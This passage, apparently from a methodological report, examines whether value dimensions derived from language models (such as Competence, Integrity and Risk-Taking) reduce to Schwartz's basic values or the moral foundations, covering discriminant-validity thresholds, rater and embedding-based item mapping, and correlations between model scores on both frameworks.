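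Suppose the researcher defines a second dimension as achievement minus conformity–rules. A model that scores 3 on achievement and 1 on conformity–rules gets 4 on the sum and 2 on the difference. The original scores can be recovered, since achievement is half of 4 + 2 and conformity–rules is half of 4 − 2. The two sets of dimensions therefore carry the same information, although no dimension in one equals a dimension in the other. With only the sum, the blend claim still holds, but the same-space claim fails because a sum of 4 could also come from scores of 2 and 2.

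The existing studies probably have too few dimensions to reproduce all ten of Schwartz's basic values. Biedma and colleagues have three main dimensions and Ye and colleagues have five. Neither set can capture all the information in ten values unless models differ in far fewer ways than people do. If the new dimensions fail to span the same space as the human frameworks only because they cannot reproduce hedonism or tradition, then the human frameworks are richer, but every new dimension may still be a blend of dimensions from those frameworks.

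Whether a dimension improves prediction depends on the outcome being predicted. Rationality, for example, might be unrelated to every human value and not help predict whether a model refuses dangerous requests, but help a lot in predicting whether the model cites evidence. A researcher who tested only refusals would find that rationality added no predictive power, even though the dimension was entirely new.

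A measure can also improve prediction without capturing anything new, because a second measure of the same trait usually helps. Suppose two questionnaires measure one trait, each with a reliability of .70, and the trait itself correlates .50 with some outcome. One questionnaire explains 17.5 percent of the variance in the outcome, and the two together explain 20.6 percent. The gain of about three percentage points comes entirely from averaging out errors.

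The two versions of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) may be a partial example. PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* describes a study of 1,410 people in the United States, India and Canada in which MFQ-2 scores correlated strongly with their MFQ-1 counterparts. The MFQ-2 still better predicted outside measures, including psychopathy and disgust sensitivity. Some of that improvement may come from better measurement, and some from splitting fairness into equality and proportionality.

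### Setting a threshold

Treating two dimensions as identical requires deciding how high their correlation must be. Psychologists usually test instead whether two measures are distinct, a property they call discriminant validity. Rönkkö and Cho define two measures as having discriminant validity if their correlation, after correction for measurement error, is low enough to regard them as measuring distinct constructs. This definition sets no cutoff, but published studies mostly treat correlations above .90 as a problem and those below .80 as harmless, and methodologists often recommend a cutoff of .85 or .90.

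The best argument for choosing the threshold before seeing the data is that researchers disagree about how to interpret correlations between .80 and .90. Rönkkö and Cho cite one group that judged self-esteem and optimism to be distinct at a corrected correlation of .83. Another group criticized grit, a measure of perseverance, as redundant with conscientiousness at .84. A difference of .01 is too small to justify opposite conclusions, so a researcher who chose the threshold afterward could find a respectable precedent for whatever they hoped to conclude about whether Competence is new.

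Pieters, Baumgartner and Pieters (2025), in *Improving the Discriminant Validation of Multi-Item Scales*, object to all fixed cutoffs below 1. They list proposals from .70 to .95 and call them arbitrary. Simulations have not settled the matter, because whoever runs one must first decide which correlations are acceptable. In the simulation behind one recommendation of .85, the researchers assumed that a true correlation of .75 was acceptable and one of .90 was not, so a cutoff between the two performed well.

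An alternative is to count two constructs as distinct whenever the confidence interval for their correlation excludes 1, since perfectly correlated constructs cannot be distinct. This avoids an arbitrary cutoff, but in large samples even very highly correlated constructs can pass. In simulations by Pieters and colleagues, the interval included 1 only when the correlation was above about .92 with 100 respondents, .96 with 500 and .98 with 1,000.

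Pieters and colleagues prefer to add a standard based on reliability. The square of two constructs' corrected correlation should be smaller than the reliability of either scale. Schwartz's three achievement items had a reliability of about .72, so the correlation would have to stay below √.72, or about .85. The rationale is that a construct should have more in common with its own scale than with another construct. But the standard also makes the verdict depend on the length of the questionnaire. Adding achievement items of the same quality would raise the permitted correlation, even though achievement and Competence themselves had not changed.

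Rönkkö and Cho replace the single cutoff with grades based on the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval. An upper limit below .80 gives no evidence of a problem, .80 to .90 indicates a marginal problem, .90 to 1 a moderate one, and 1 or above a severe one. They offer these grades as guidelines that researchers can adjust. The grades suit the question about language models better than a yes-or-no rule, but they need two adjustments.

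The grades are meant to catch researchers who claim too readily that two scales differ. Someone who claims that Competence is achievement has the burden of proving that the correlation is high, and a wide interval that reaches 1 is not enough. A fair rule, written down in advance, would accept identity if the whole interval lay above .90, reject it if the whole interval lay below .80, and otherwise leave the question open.

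The other concerns sample size, because counting the same few models under different prompts as separate respondents makes the interval too narrow. For an observed correlation of .85, the ordinary formula would give an interval from .83 to .87 if the 693 respondents in the study by Ye and colleagues were independent, but from .72 to .92 if only the study's 33 models were counted. With 33 models, any correlation between about .63 and .95 would leave the question open under the rule just described. Intervals for corrected correlations are usually wider still, since the reliabilities are themselves estimates.

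A correlation that passes the usual thresholds still falls short of strict reduction. Two constructs that correlate at .85 after correction for unreliability share 72 percent of their reliable variance, and at .90 they share 81 percent. A researcher who equates Competence with achievement at .85 ignores 28 percent of the reliable variance in Competence. This may be reasonable in practice, but the remainder could still matter for some outcome. If .90 is the standard for reducing a dimension to one human construct, then a claim that it is a blend of several should require them to explain at least 81 percent of its reliable variance together.

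A low correlation can also mislead. Rönkkö and Cho describe two thermometers, one that works only above freezing and one that works only below it. Both measure temperature, but their readings correlate at only about .45 because, at any temperature, one of them is stuck at zero. The same could happen with language models if nearly all tuned models score at the top of a Competence scale and at the bottom of an achievement scale. The few remaining differences would then be weak evidence about whether the scales measure the same thing, so it helps to check the spread of scores before comparing any correlation with a threshold.

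### How far the human frameworks reduce to each other

Psychologists treat Schwartz's values and the moral foundations as separate, so the relation between them is a benchmark for judging whether a new dimension is separate too. If the foundations turned out to be blends of values, it would be odd to reject Competence as a separate dimension because it is also a blend of values.

Graham, Nosek and colleagues (2011), in *Mapping the Moral Domain*, developed the original moral foundations questionnaire partly because they thought that value inventories don't measure all moral concerns. Later studies mostly support this view, although they also find a good deal of overlap between moral concerns and values.

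The largest of these studies, Feldman (2021), combined five cross-cultural samples with 32,492 people in total. People who put self-transcendence above self-enhancement tended to endorse the individualizing foundations, care and fairness. People who put conservation above openness to change tended to endorse the binding foundations. The correlations also rose and fell in a wave around Schwartz's circle, as his theory predicts.

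Feldman also tested whether each framework predicted something the other missed. Both did, for moral attitudes, moral behavior and individual differences. This is good evidence against full reduction in either direction, including the idea that the foundations are just positions on the circle. The evidence would be stronger without measurement error, which can produce some gain in prediction by itself.

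*How and When Do Personal Values Guide Our Attitudes and Sociality*, an earlier meta-analysis by Boer and Fischer, found much the same two links, using social attitudes to represent the foundations. Attitudes related to care and fairness were linked to the contrast between focus on oneself and focus on others, while attitudes related to authority and purity, such as political and religious ones, were linked to openness versus conservation. Attitudes toward one's own group were less consistent, and national context shaped them as much as underlying motives did. If the place of loyalty among the values varies between countries, a pattern found in people may not carry over to models.

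All of this could partly reflect how people fill in questionnaires. Someone who agrees readily with any statement will score high on both frameworks. Zapko-Willmes and colleagues reduced this problem by collecting both self-ratings and ratings by people who knew the participants, for 924 participants. An informant does not share the participant's answering habits, so agreement between a participant's self-reported values and an informant's report of that participant's moral concerns is more convincing than agreement between two self-reports.

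Conservation and the binding foundations partly converged across raters, as expected. Self-transcendence and the individualizing foundations were also expected to converge, but they were structurally divergent despite their similar content. This is a strong reason not to rely on item meaning alone.

They also compared 555 pairs of twins to estimate how far the same genetic differences underlie two traits. Conservation and the binding foundations shared substantial genetic influences but also had distinct ones. Self-transcendence and the individualizing foundations were genetically linked too, even though they diverged structurally. So two constructs can share some causes and still be different. Similarly, in models, training on the same text could influence both Competence and achievement without making them identical.

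*Personality traits and personal values*, a meta-analysis of 60 studies, provides a similar benchmark by comparing Schwartz's values with the five main personality traits. It found consistent relationships that made theoretical sense but were generally not large, and concluded that traits and values are distinct constructs. Competence could likewise be distinct from human values even if it were consistently linked to several of them.

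### Overlap within the human frameworks

Constructs within a single framework are often harder to separate than the two frameworks are. *Testing the discriminant validity of Schwartz' Portrait Value Questionnaire items* (Beierlein, Davidov and colleagues, 2012) starts from a problem in the European Social Survey, which uses a 21-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire. Three pairs of neighboring values correlated so highly that researchers could not model them as separate factors: universalism and benevolence, conformity and tradition, and power and achievement. Some researchers had proposed merging the values in each pair.

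Beierlein and colleagues examined the longer, 40-item version in a representative sample of 1,966 Germans. Part of the trouble was that some items loaded on two values. An item about being rich, meant to measure power, also loaded .45 on the part of achievement that concerns showing success. Some values were also internally divided. The part of universalism that concerns society correlated about as strongly with benevolence (.69) as with the part of universalism that concerns the environment (.70).

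They then gave 325 students a new set of narrower items and dropped two items that fit more than one value. This version counts the environment as a separate value, and all eleven values could be modeled at once. The highest correlation was .58, between security and conformity. The table compares the difficult pairs in the two samples. All the figures are correlations between factors, which allow for measurement error.

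| Pair | Representative sample, older items | Students, narrower items |
|---|---|---|
| Tradition and conformity | .76 | .34 |
| Societal concern (universalism) and benevolence | .69 | .48 |
| Ambition (achievement) and power | .59 | .37 |

Some of the drop may be due to the change from the general population to students, but item choice clearly matters a great deal. The new items were an improvement, though for several values they covered only one of two parts. Likewise, a single correlation between Competence and achievement would describe only one pair of scales, and it takes several sets of items to say much about the constructs.

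The moral foundations have comparable problems. Zakharin and Bates (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, used samples totaling 11,496 people and found that none of the previously proposed models of the original questionnaire fit adequately. Their own model kept care and fairness but replaced the three binding foundations with five. De Buck and Pauwels (2023), in *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, also failed to recover five factors from a 20-item Dutch version given to 1,496 students. A second instrument fit the five-factor model, but its subscales correlated highly with one another.

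A stricter test is to measure the same constructs by two methods. Campbell and Fiske, who introduced discriminant validity in 1959, required that measures of one trait by two methods correlate more highly than measures of two traits by the same method. In data from *Moral trade‐offs reveal foundational representations that predict unique variance in political attitudes*, the foundations often fail this requirement. Authority and purity correlated .70 on the standard questionnaire, and authority and loyalty .69. But loyalty on the questionnaire correlated only .32 with loyalty on a task about moral trade-offs, and the corresponding figures for care, fairness and authority were .37, .35 and .59. These correlations are not corrected for measurement error, and correction would raise all of them, but their ordering is still a problem for moral foundations theory.

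### The same standard for new dimensions

A model-derived dimension should not have to be more distinct from Schwartz's values than those values are from each other. Psychologists still treat tradition and conformity as separate values, although the two correlated .76 in a representative sample. If Competence correlated .76 with achievement, that by itself would be a poor reason to discard it. The dimensions found by Biedma and colleagues or by Ye and colleagues also should not be rejected just because a factor model fits them imperfectly, since the same rule would reject the moral foundations.

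This argument defends a new dimension against the identity claim but does little against the blend claim. A Competence dimension could be about as distinct from achievement as tradition is from conformity and still be just another part of Schwartz's circle. The moral foundations are a fairer standard for judging whether a dimension lies outside Schwartz's theory, because they predict moral attitudes and behavior beyond what values predict. A new dimension would likewise need to predict an outcome, chosen in advance, beyond what both human frameworks predict.

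The benchmark should also come from the same respondents as the test. Correlations among values in Germans may differ greatly from those among language models, especially when prompts create most of the differences among the models. A correlation of .90 between Competence and achievement across a set of models is much stronger evidence that they are one construct if the other human values correlate at about .40 in those models. If tradition and conformity, or even achievement and benevolence, also correlate at .90, the result reflects how little the models' value profiles differ more than anything specific to Competence.

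## Mapping items from one framework onto the other

Researchers can test coverage, unlike the other four claims, without scoring any respondents. They need the words or statements behind a dimension, and raters to decide where each one belongs among Schwartz's values or the moral foundations. The test takes little effort and helps researchers choose human scales for the later tests. For example, comparing Competence with achievement alone would be of little use if most of Competence's words belonged under benevolence.

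### How to do the mapping

Raters need written definitions because labels alone are ambiguous. For example, whether "accuracy" belongs under achievement depends on whether the definition of achievement includes competence. Schwartz's original definition did, but the 2012 version does not. The definitions should also make clear whose goal counts. An assistant that encourages a user to seek a promotion supports the user's achievement, which is different from wanting success for itself.

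Single words also need context. "Transparency" could concern a government's decisions, a company's prices or a model's reasoning. The 140 statements in *Beyond Value Benchmarks* provide that context. For example, the statement that transparency in decision-making is a moral requirement in public institutions has the labels universalism–concern, fairness and authority. The models listed the ValueLex words without context, so someone who isn't rating them could write a one-sentence explanation of each.

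Raters should be able to give an item several labels or none. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, a statement can have several moral foundations but must have exactly one primary basic value. Requiring one value makes sense for placing statements on Schwartz's circle, but in a test of reduction it would assign a Schwartz value even to items that fit none.

At least two raters should work independently and report how far they agree beyond chance. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which is observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by 1 minus chance agreement. Suppose two raters each mark three of ten words as "none", and two of those words are the same. They agree on eight of the ten words. Raters who each picked three words at random would agree on 58 percent on average, so kappa is (.80 − .58)/(1 − .58), or about .52. Raters should also report their agreement on "none" separately, because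 the items marked "none" are the ones that could refute the coverage claim.

Finally, the mapping should run in both directions. Mapping the new dimensions onto the human frameworks finds words that don't fit those frameworks, and the reverse mapping finds human values that the new dimensions leave out. Two experts checked the statements in *Beyond Value Benchmarks* for coverage of Schwartz's whole circle of values. All 140 statements fit his theory, but their coverage is uneven. Universalism–concern is the primary value of 42 statements and hedonism of only one, while three of his nineteen values (stimulation, humility and power–resources) are not primary for any.

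### Ten words from ValueLex

The table applies the procedure to ten words that Biedma and colleagues give as examples of their dimensions. This report's author was the only rater, so the assignments illustrate the method and are not evidence about the dimensions.

| Word | ValueLex dimension | Closest basic value | Closest moral foundation | Case for "none" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Competence | Achievement, by its older definition | None | Strong: it concerns whether answers are correct, whoever benefits |
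| Efficiency | Competence | Achievement, by its older definition | None | Strong: it is a means to almost any goal |
| Helpful | Competence | Benevolence | Care | Weak |
| Empathy | Character | Benevolence | Care | Weak |
| Altruism | Character | Universalism or benevolence | Care | Weak |
| Fairness | Integrity | Universalism | Fairness | Weak |
| Transparency | Integrity | Universalism | Fairness | Moderate: neither definition mentions openness about one's own workings |
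| Accountability | Integrity | Conformity | Fairness | Moderate: answering for one's mistakes goes beyond following rules |
| Explainability | Integrity | None | None | Strong: it is a property of a system's design |
| Confidentiality | Integrity | Benevolence, as trustworthiness | Loyalty | Moderate: it may only mean data protection |

How much the human frameworks cover depends heavily on the matching rules. They cover four of the ten words if a moderate case for "none" is enough to count a word as uncovered. They cover nine, all except explainability, if any plausible match counts and achievement keeps its older definition. Readers would therefore learn very little from a figure of "40 percent" or "90 percent" reported without these rules.

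The words that map easily are mostly about treating people well, while the doubtful ones are mostly about doing a job properly. The easy words include "helpful", which Biedma and colleagues put under Competence but which fits benevolence and care much better than achievement. The "none" label means only that a word lies outside these two frameworks. Other human constructs may cover accuracy, for example, since accountants value it too.

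Context would change several rows. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* classifies a statement about holding people accountable when they benefit from unjust systems as universalism–concern, not conformity. It classifies another statement, about not leaking information that could endanger one's team, as societal security, with loyalty and authority as its foundations. A chatbot keeping a user's medical history private is rather different from an employee protecting the team.

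### The mapping that Biedma and colleagues give

Biedma and colleagues compare whole dimensions, not individual words, with Schwartz's values. They see elements of achievement and power in Competence, and of benevolence and universalism in Character. They think Integrity resembles conformity, tradition and security but is more specific to language models. They present these resemblances as partial, so they are not claiming that the dimensions reduce to Schwartz's values.

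These three sets of values are exactly three of Schwartz's four higher-order groups: self-enhancement, self-transcendence and conservation. The researchers therefore probably matched each dimension to a group and assigned it all of that group's values, whether or not the words supported each one.

The published words support some of the matches much better than others. Empathy and kindness clearly fit benevolence. But none of the example words for Competence concerns status or control over others, so they do not support the match with power. None of the words for Integrity concerns custom or religion, so the match with tradition has no visible support either. When Biedma and colleagues score models on Schwartz's values, they themselves report that tradition has little relevance to the models. Integrity also includes "fairness", "justice" and "unbiased", which fit universalism, but the mapping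 connects universalism only with Character.

Some items in Character also fit the mapping poorly. Its Idealistic part includes "patriotism", which suggests loyalty or societal security, and "freedom", which belongs with self-direction. Self-direction is part of openness to change, the only higher-order group that the mapping leaves out.

### Is there any achievement in Competence?

Ye and colleagues found no terms for achievement, self-direction or hedonism in the ValueLex word lists. This is compatible with the claim that Competence contains achievement, because the two findings are based on different standards.

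Ye and colleagues measured cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way. They took their cutoff of .53 from an earlier project, whose method they also used to remove near-duplicates from their own list. A cutoff for near-duplicates is better suited to deciding whether two labels mean almost the same thing than to deciding whether a narrow term belongs under a broad value. For example, "accuracy" could be part of achievement without being a synonym for it.

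The cutoff may be stricter than it looks. Ye and colleagues describe the 745 terms as coming from tuned models, but Biedma and colleagues report only 197 terms from tuned models and 564 from untuned ones. Those add up to 761, so the list probably includes both sets. The published sample from untuned models contains "independence" and "leisure". If those words were on the list, "independence" was not similar enough to count as self-direction, nor "leisure" as hedonism.

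Even with a looser cutoff, doing a task accurately would not be the same goal as succeeding in the eyes of others. A proofreader may care about catching every error in a text that will appear without her name on it. The words listed under Competence, such as "completeness", "factual" and "informative", suggest the proofreader's goal, and none of them is about ambition, influence or recognition.

So the link that Biedma and colleagues draw depends on the older definition of achievement, because their published words give the link almost no support under the 2012 definition.

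Ye and colleagues argue that achievement does appear in models if researchers ask them for advice instead of a list. Their examples include encouragement to take a challenging course for the sake of long-term goals and a career. A rater who asks what this advice promotes would choose achievement. But the career is the user's, so a rater who asks what the assistant wants for itself might choose benevolence or "none". The same ambiguity affects any dimension that researchers derive from advice, including Self-Competence.

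### Experts and other trained people as raters

Human raters who know the theory can draw distinctions that aren't clear from a label, such as between cooperating out of care and cooperating to avoid trouble. They are slow, but the 197 terms from tuned models are few enough to rate by hand. A more serious problem is that even careful raters often disagree.

Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, had twelve annotators label 1,000 short Russian texts with one of the ten basic values each. Two annotators independently labeled each text, using a guide with definitions and examples, and they chose the same value for 62.4 percent of the texts. With ten roughly equally common values, chance agreement is about 10 percent, so kappa is .58. The texts were unusually clear examples, since the researchers had kept only those on which two language models agreed.

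Much of the disagreement probably comes from texts that express more than one value. At least one of the two annotators agreed with the models' label for 95 percent of the texts, but both agreed for only 61 percent. This is a good reason to allow several labels per text.

### Embeddings as raters

Psychologists already use embeddings to compare thousands of items quickly and look for duplicate scales. *The Prediction-Measurement Gap* (Plisiecki, 2026) describes how Wulff and Mata searched 459 psychological scales for cases of jingle and jangle by comparing the embeddings of questionnaire items with those of construct labels. Some of the results looked sensible, but according to Plisiecki the cutoff for flagging a scale remained largely arbitrary. The .53 in the ValueLex comparison raises the same problem. A lower cutoff finds more duplicates, and nothing in the embeddings indicates where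 to set it.

Embeddings can also have trouble with opposites. Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025) explain in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* that Wulff and Mata trained their embedding model on 200,000 pairs of personality items and the correlations between them, but ignored whether each correlation was positive or negative. A model trained this way can treat "meticulous" and "careless" as closely related. Ordinary embeddings have a similar problem. In the personality questionnaire that Yanitski and Westbury analyzed, items with opposite meanings from the same trait had an average similarity of .58, compared with .57 for items from different traits. This matters a great deal for Schwartz's theory, because the conflicts between values define its circle.

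Pellert and colleagues offer a simple remedy. Statements in a questionnaire resemble one another in grammar and style, which raises all their similarities. They therefore average the embeddings of all the items and subtract this average from each one. Suppose two opposite items have the embeddings (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their cosine similarity is .80. The average is (3, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a similarity of −1. (Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the change is less dramatic.)

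With this correction, the embeddings of Schwartz's 57 items reproduced much of his circle, explaining 55 percent of the variance in how similar his values are to one another in human data. That is impressive for a method that uses no respondents, but the items were full sentences that psychologists had written to measure particular values.

Single words are harder to map. *COMPASS 2.0* (2026) examined 702 items and definitions from 35 sets, most of them clinical. In a typical set, only 5 percent of the items had their nearest neighbor in the wrong subject area. For a personality test made of short adjectives, the figure was 70 percent, mostly because the adjectives resembled the one-word names of items on clinicians' rating scales. ValueLex terms are also mostly single words, so the basic value nearest to each term may depend as much on the form of the text as on its meaning. It would be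 better to embed a definition of each word and several questionnaire items for each value. Groups of items also give steadier results than single items. In a study that Yanitski and Westbury cite, a model's predictions correlated .59 with the observed correlations between single items and .84 with those between whole scales.

### Language models as raters

A language model can use definitions and context to choose a label, and can explain its choice. Chetvergov and colleagues gave their 1,000 texts to 21 models and analyzed the 20 that reliably gave usable answers. The models' first choice matched the reference label 68.3 percent of the time, and the label was among their first three choices 89.2 percent of the time. The best model, Gemma-4-26B, matched it with its first choice 85.9 percent of the time. Most of the models the study names are fairly small, so the strongest current models may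 do better. The prompt also gave only the names of the values, without definitions.

The direction of the errors matters more than their number, because errors in one direction do not cancel out.

| Reference value | Value the models chose instead | Share of texts | Share in the opposite direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
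| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |

If a word list contained 20 universalism terms and 20 benevolence terms, errors at these rates would move about six terms from universalism to benevolence and fewer than one the other way. Character would then look more like pure benevolence than it is. Integrity could similarly appear to be about security even though its words are about following rules. The models tended to make this second error by classifying terms by the safe outcome of following a rule instead of the rule itself.

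Models also make different errors. One version of Qwen labeled 80 percent of the universalism texts as benevolence, and GLM-4.7-Flash labeled 41 percent of the achievement texts as self-direction. Errors were no more similar within a model family than across families. A mapping by one model is therefore about as reliable as a mapping by one person, and several models should rate each item before anyone relies on the result. Asking models to rank the values instead of choosing one would also help, because the correct value was usually in the top three.

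### Forced assignment

When raters have to choose a human value for every item, coverage is complete by design, which can hide a large share of items that fit none of the values. While choosing their texts, Chetvergov and colleagues had one model label 43,165 candidates with a basic value, then had GPT-4.1-mini label them again with "none" as an option. GPT-4.1-mini chose "none" for about 19 percent of the texts overall, and for 12 to 31 percent depending on the first model's label. The two models agreed on only a third of the candidates. Later, the annotators and the 21 models had to choose one of the ten values for each selected text. That was reasonable for a study of how models confuse the values, but it would not work for testing coverage.

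*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a larger example. The researchers put 242 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and attitudes, to 106 models. They linked each question to one or more of the ten basic values, with a plus or minus sign for its direction, and converted the answers into a score for each value. They did the same with the answers of about 95,000 people. Most models' scores were farther from those of the closest country than any two countries' scores were from each other.

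This difference is striking, but the analysis could only show differences in Schwartz's ten values, because every question contributes to at least one of the ten scores. Suppose that models differed from people only in how much they cared about honesty, and that the questions on honesty counted toward benevolence. The analysis would show an unusual level of benevolence. Zhang and colleagues wanted a common scale for models and people, and they acknowledge that human scales may miss values that only models have. Their results should not count as evidence that the human values are enough to describe models.

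Forced assignment can also make the human frameworks seem to fit worse than they do. To compare their own dimensions with Schwartz's, Ye and colleagues assigned each of their value terms to a basic value by embedding similarity, then tested how well the resulting groups fit the models' scores. Terms that belong nowhere in Schwartz's theory would still be put in a group and reduce its fit, so a poor fit could come from the assignments rather than the theory.

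Ye and colleagues provide a fairer estimate, from a check in which a text could match no value at all. Schwartz's ten values covered 93 percent of the 512 real conversations they examined between people and models. Their own list of 123 values covered every conversation, but a list twelve times as long has many more chances to match something. They had also selected types of conversation that were likely to involve values. A conversation counted as covered if even one of its values was on the list, so the result does not mean that Schwartz's theory covers 93 percent of the values that models express.

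### Linking items to the values people hold

All these raters judge which value a text seems to express. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026) reviewed 17 influential papers that measure social concepts by computing scores from text, and found that only one had fully checked its measure against an independent instrument. *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) bases its mapping on such a check.

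One study collected 104 questions that people had put to language models, an advice column or a Reddit forum, and had GPT-4o write five different answers to each. An average of 46 people rated how similar each answer was to their own thoughts, and the same people filled in a 21-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire. An answer counts as an item for a value if its similarity ratings correlate at .3 or higher with people's scores on that value. No one has to decide what the answer means, and an answer that doesn't reach .3 for any value gets no label.

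The results raise doubts about labels based on judgment alone. Han and colleagues ran the same test on texts from two earlier collections, one labeled by people and one by language models. Only 5 percent of the human-labeled texts and 10 percent of the model-labeled texts matched their original labels. Of the answers GPT-4o wrote to express a particular value, about 11 percent did so.

Han and colleagues blame the annotators' biases and stereotypes, but there are less damaging explanations. A 21-item questionnaire has only about two items per value, so its scores contain a lot of error, which lowers every correlation. The samples were also small. With 46 people, a text whose true correlation is .3 has only about an even chance of showing a correlation above .3. An 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result would take about 85 people. A text can also be about a value without appealing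 to people who hold it, as when people who value conformity find a sentence praising obedience pompous.

Small samples also produce false matches. The 520 answers and ten values give 5,200 correlations, of which 549 met the standard. With 46 people, a correlation exceeds .3 in either direction by chance about 4 percent of the time, so roughly 220 would have passed even if no answer were related to any value. Up to 40 percent of the links could be accidental. Retesting the links with a second sample of raters would remove most of the accidental ones.

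With larger samples, the method could help settle the dispute over achievement. Researchers could write replies in which an assistant shows a concern for accuracy, for instance by correcting a small error in a user's figures without being asked. People would rate how similar each reply is to their own thinking, then complete Schwartz's full questionnaire and, because *Value Portrait* does not cover the moral foundations, the MFQ-2. If the replies appealed mainly to people who value achievement, that would support the mapping by Biedma and colleagues. If they appealed more to people who value self-direction, that would favor the view that accuracy is a matter of mastery.

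If the ratings didn't correlate with any Schwartz value or moral foundation, accuracy might lie outside both frameworks, or nearly everyone might have approved of the replies, leaving too little variation for any correlation. The spread of the ratings would help distinguish the two. Replies that set accuracy against speed or tact would produce more disagreement and so make a better test.

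## Correlating scores on the two sets of dimensions

Two dimensions can contain different words and still rank the same models in the same order. Researchers can test this by scoring each model on both sets of dimensions and correlating the scores. The only published table of such correlations for model-derived values seems to be in an appendix by Ye and colleagues, who compared their five factors with Schwartz's ten basic values. Some of the correlations are high, but how much they mean depends on how the researchers obtained the scores.

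### How to run the comparison

The respondents should be different models, preferably from many developers. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) reports a similar comparison for personality. Contreras wrote 300 questionnaire items about things assistants do, such as refusing harmless requests, and gave each item to 25 models 30 times. The answers yielded five factors, which Contreras correlated with the Big Five, the standard human personality traits, with each model as one data point. The largest of the 25 correlations was .53, and none stayed significant after correcting for the number of tests.

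Contreras concludes that the factors are distinct from the Big Five. But with 25 models, a correlation had to exceed about .59 to remain significant after that correction, so a study of this size can easily miss a large overlap. An observed correlation of .53, for example, has a 95% confidence interval of about .17 to .76.

The two sets of scores should come from separate text. If a model happens to advise one user to quit a safe job and both scores include that answer, it raises Risk-Taking and lowers security, so a chance event adds to the correlation. Researchers can avoid this by scoring the model-derived dimensions from half of the questions and the human values from the other half. Ye and colleagues scored each of their 123 values from the answers to all 123 questions, and they don't mention using other answers for Schwartz's values.

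Some respondents also endorse nearly everything. If this tendency accounts for half the variance in each of two otherwise unrelated scores, the scores will correlate at .50. *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the scoring method behind the table, reports signs of this tendency in 17 models. When the models answered questionnaires, nearly all the correlations among Schwartz's values were positive, even between values that conflict in people.

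The usual remedy is to subtract each respondent's average score, but this didn't restore Schwartz's pattern in those 17 models. It also pushes correlations below zero. If *k* scores have equal variance after the subtraction, their average correlation is −1/(*k* − 1), which is −.11 for ten values and −.25 for five factors. Subtracting the average over a long list, such as all 123 values, is therefore better than subtracting the average over the five factors alone.

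Finally, the confidence intervals have to account for the fact that one model's answers under 21 prompts are not independent. In a cluster bootstrap, the researcher draws models at random with replacement, keeps all the answers of each model drawn, recalculates the correlation, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95 percent of the results is the confidence interval. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks and resampled whole model families, because related models tend to get similar scores. Ye and colleagues used the same 21 prompts for every model, so a bootstrap of their data should resample the prompts too.

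### Five factors against ten values

The table gives all 50 correlations that Ye and colleagues report, with Schwartz's values in their order around the circle.

| Basic value | Social Responsibility | Risk-Taking | Rule-Following | Self-Competence | Rationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | .049 | **.595** | −.356 | .164 | .083 |
| Stimulation | .040 | .584 | −.196 | .310 | −.096 |
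| Hedonism | −.295 | .491 | −.319 | .049 | −.272 |
| Achievement | .005 | .240 | .198 | **.655** | .062 |
| Power | −.351 | .159 | −.197 | .101 | −.098 |
| Security | .318 | **−.779** | **.624** | −.057 | .211 |
| Conformity | −.119 | **−.715** | .424 | −.133 | .171 |
| Tradition | .188 | −.570 | .360 | −.063 | −.113 |
| Benevolence | **.645** | .087 | .093 | .109 | .117 |
| Universalism | .412 | .177 | −.154 | .114 | **.465** |

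General endorsement doesn't seem to be a serious problem here. If it were strong, nearly all of the entries would be positive, but 18 of the 50 are negative, and the five column averages are between .03 and .12.

Ye and colleagues point out that Social Responsibility correlates strongly with benevolence, Rule-Following with security, and Self-Competence with achievement. They conclude that models partly resemble people. They also note that Rationality correlates below .5 with each of Schwartz's values, which they take as a difference between models and people.

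Their discussion leaves out Risk-Taking, although it has the largest entry in the table. Risk-Taking correlates positively with self-direction and stimulation, negatively with security, conformity and tradition, and hardly at all with benevolence. This pattern is very close to Schwartz's axis from openness to change to conservation, so Risk-Taking is the factor with the best case for reducing to Schwartz's values.

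This can be true even if no single value matches Risk-Taking. Suppose we put each respondent's self-direction and security scores on the same scale, then subtract security from self-direction. Risk-Taking would correlate .97 with the difference if the two values were uncorrelated, and .79 if they correlated at −.50. Ye and colleagues do not report the correlation between self-direction and security.

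Part of this match comes from the words in the factor. The 24 values in Risk-Taking include "stimulation", as well as "conformity", "tradition", "safety" and "stability" counted in reverse. The factor does resemble Schwartz's axis, because these words describe that axis, but the correlations are not independent evidence of the resemblance.

The same problem is worse for Self-Competence, because it has only six values and one of them is "achievement". Its alpha of .761 implies an average correlation of about .35 between the six. A typical one would then correlate about .67 with the total of all six, which includes it, but only about .50 with the total of the other five. The reported correlation with Schwartz's achievement is .655, close to the .67 we would expect if the evaluator had scored the same word for both measures.

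The rest of the Self-Competence column also looks unlike achievement in people, which correlates positively with power and negatively with benevolence. Self-Competence correlates at .101 with power and .109 with benevolence. Its .655 correlation with achievement may come mostly from the word "achievement" appearing in both measures. Alternatively, achievement and power may be hardly related in these respondents, in which case even a perfect measure of achievement would show almost no correlation with power. The correlations among the ten Schwartz scores would help to settle this, and so would leaving "achievement" out of the factor.

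### Correcting for unreliability

Measurement error makes correlations smaller. To estimate what the correlation would be without it, we divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

corrected *r* = observed *r* / √(reliability of one score × reliability of the other).

Ye and colleagues report an alpha for each factor but no reliability for the Schwartz scores, so the table shows the result for assumed reliabilities of .80 and .70.

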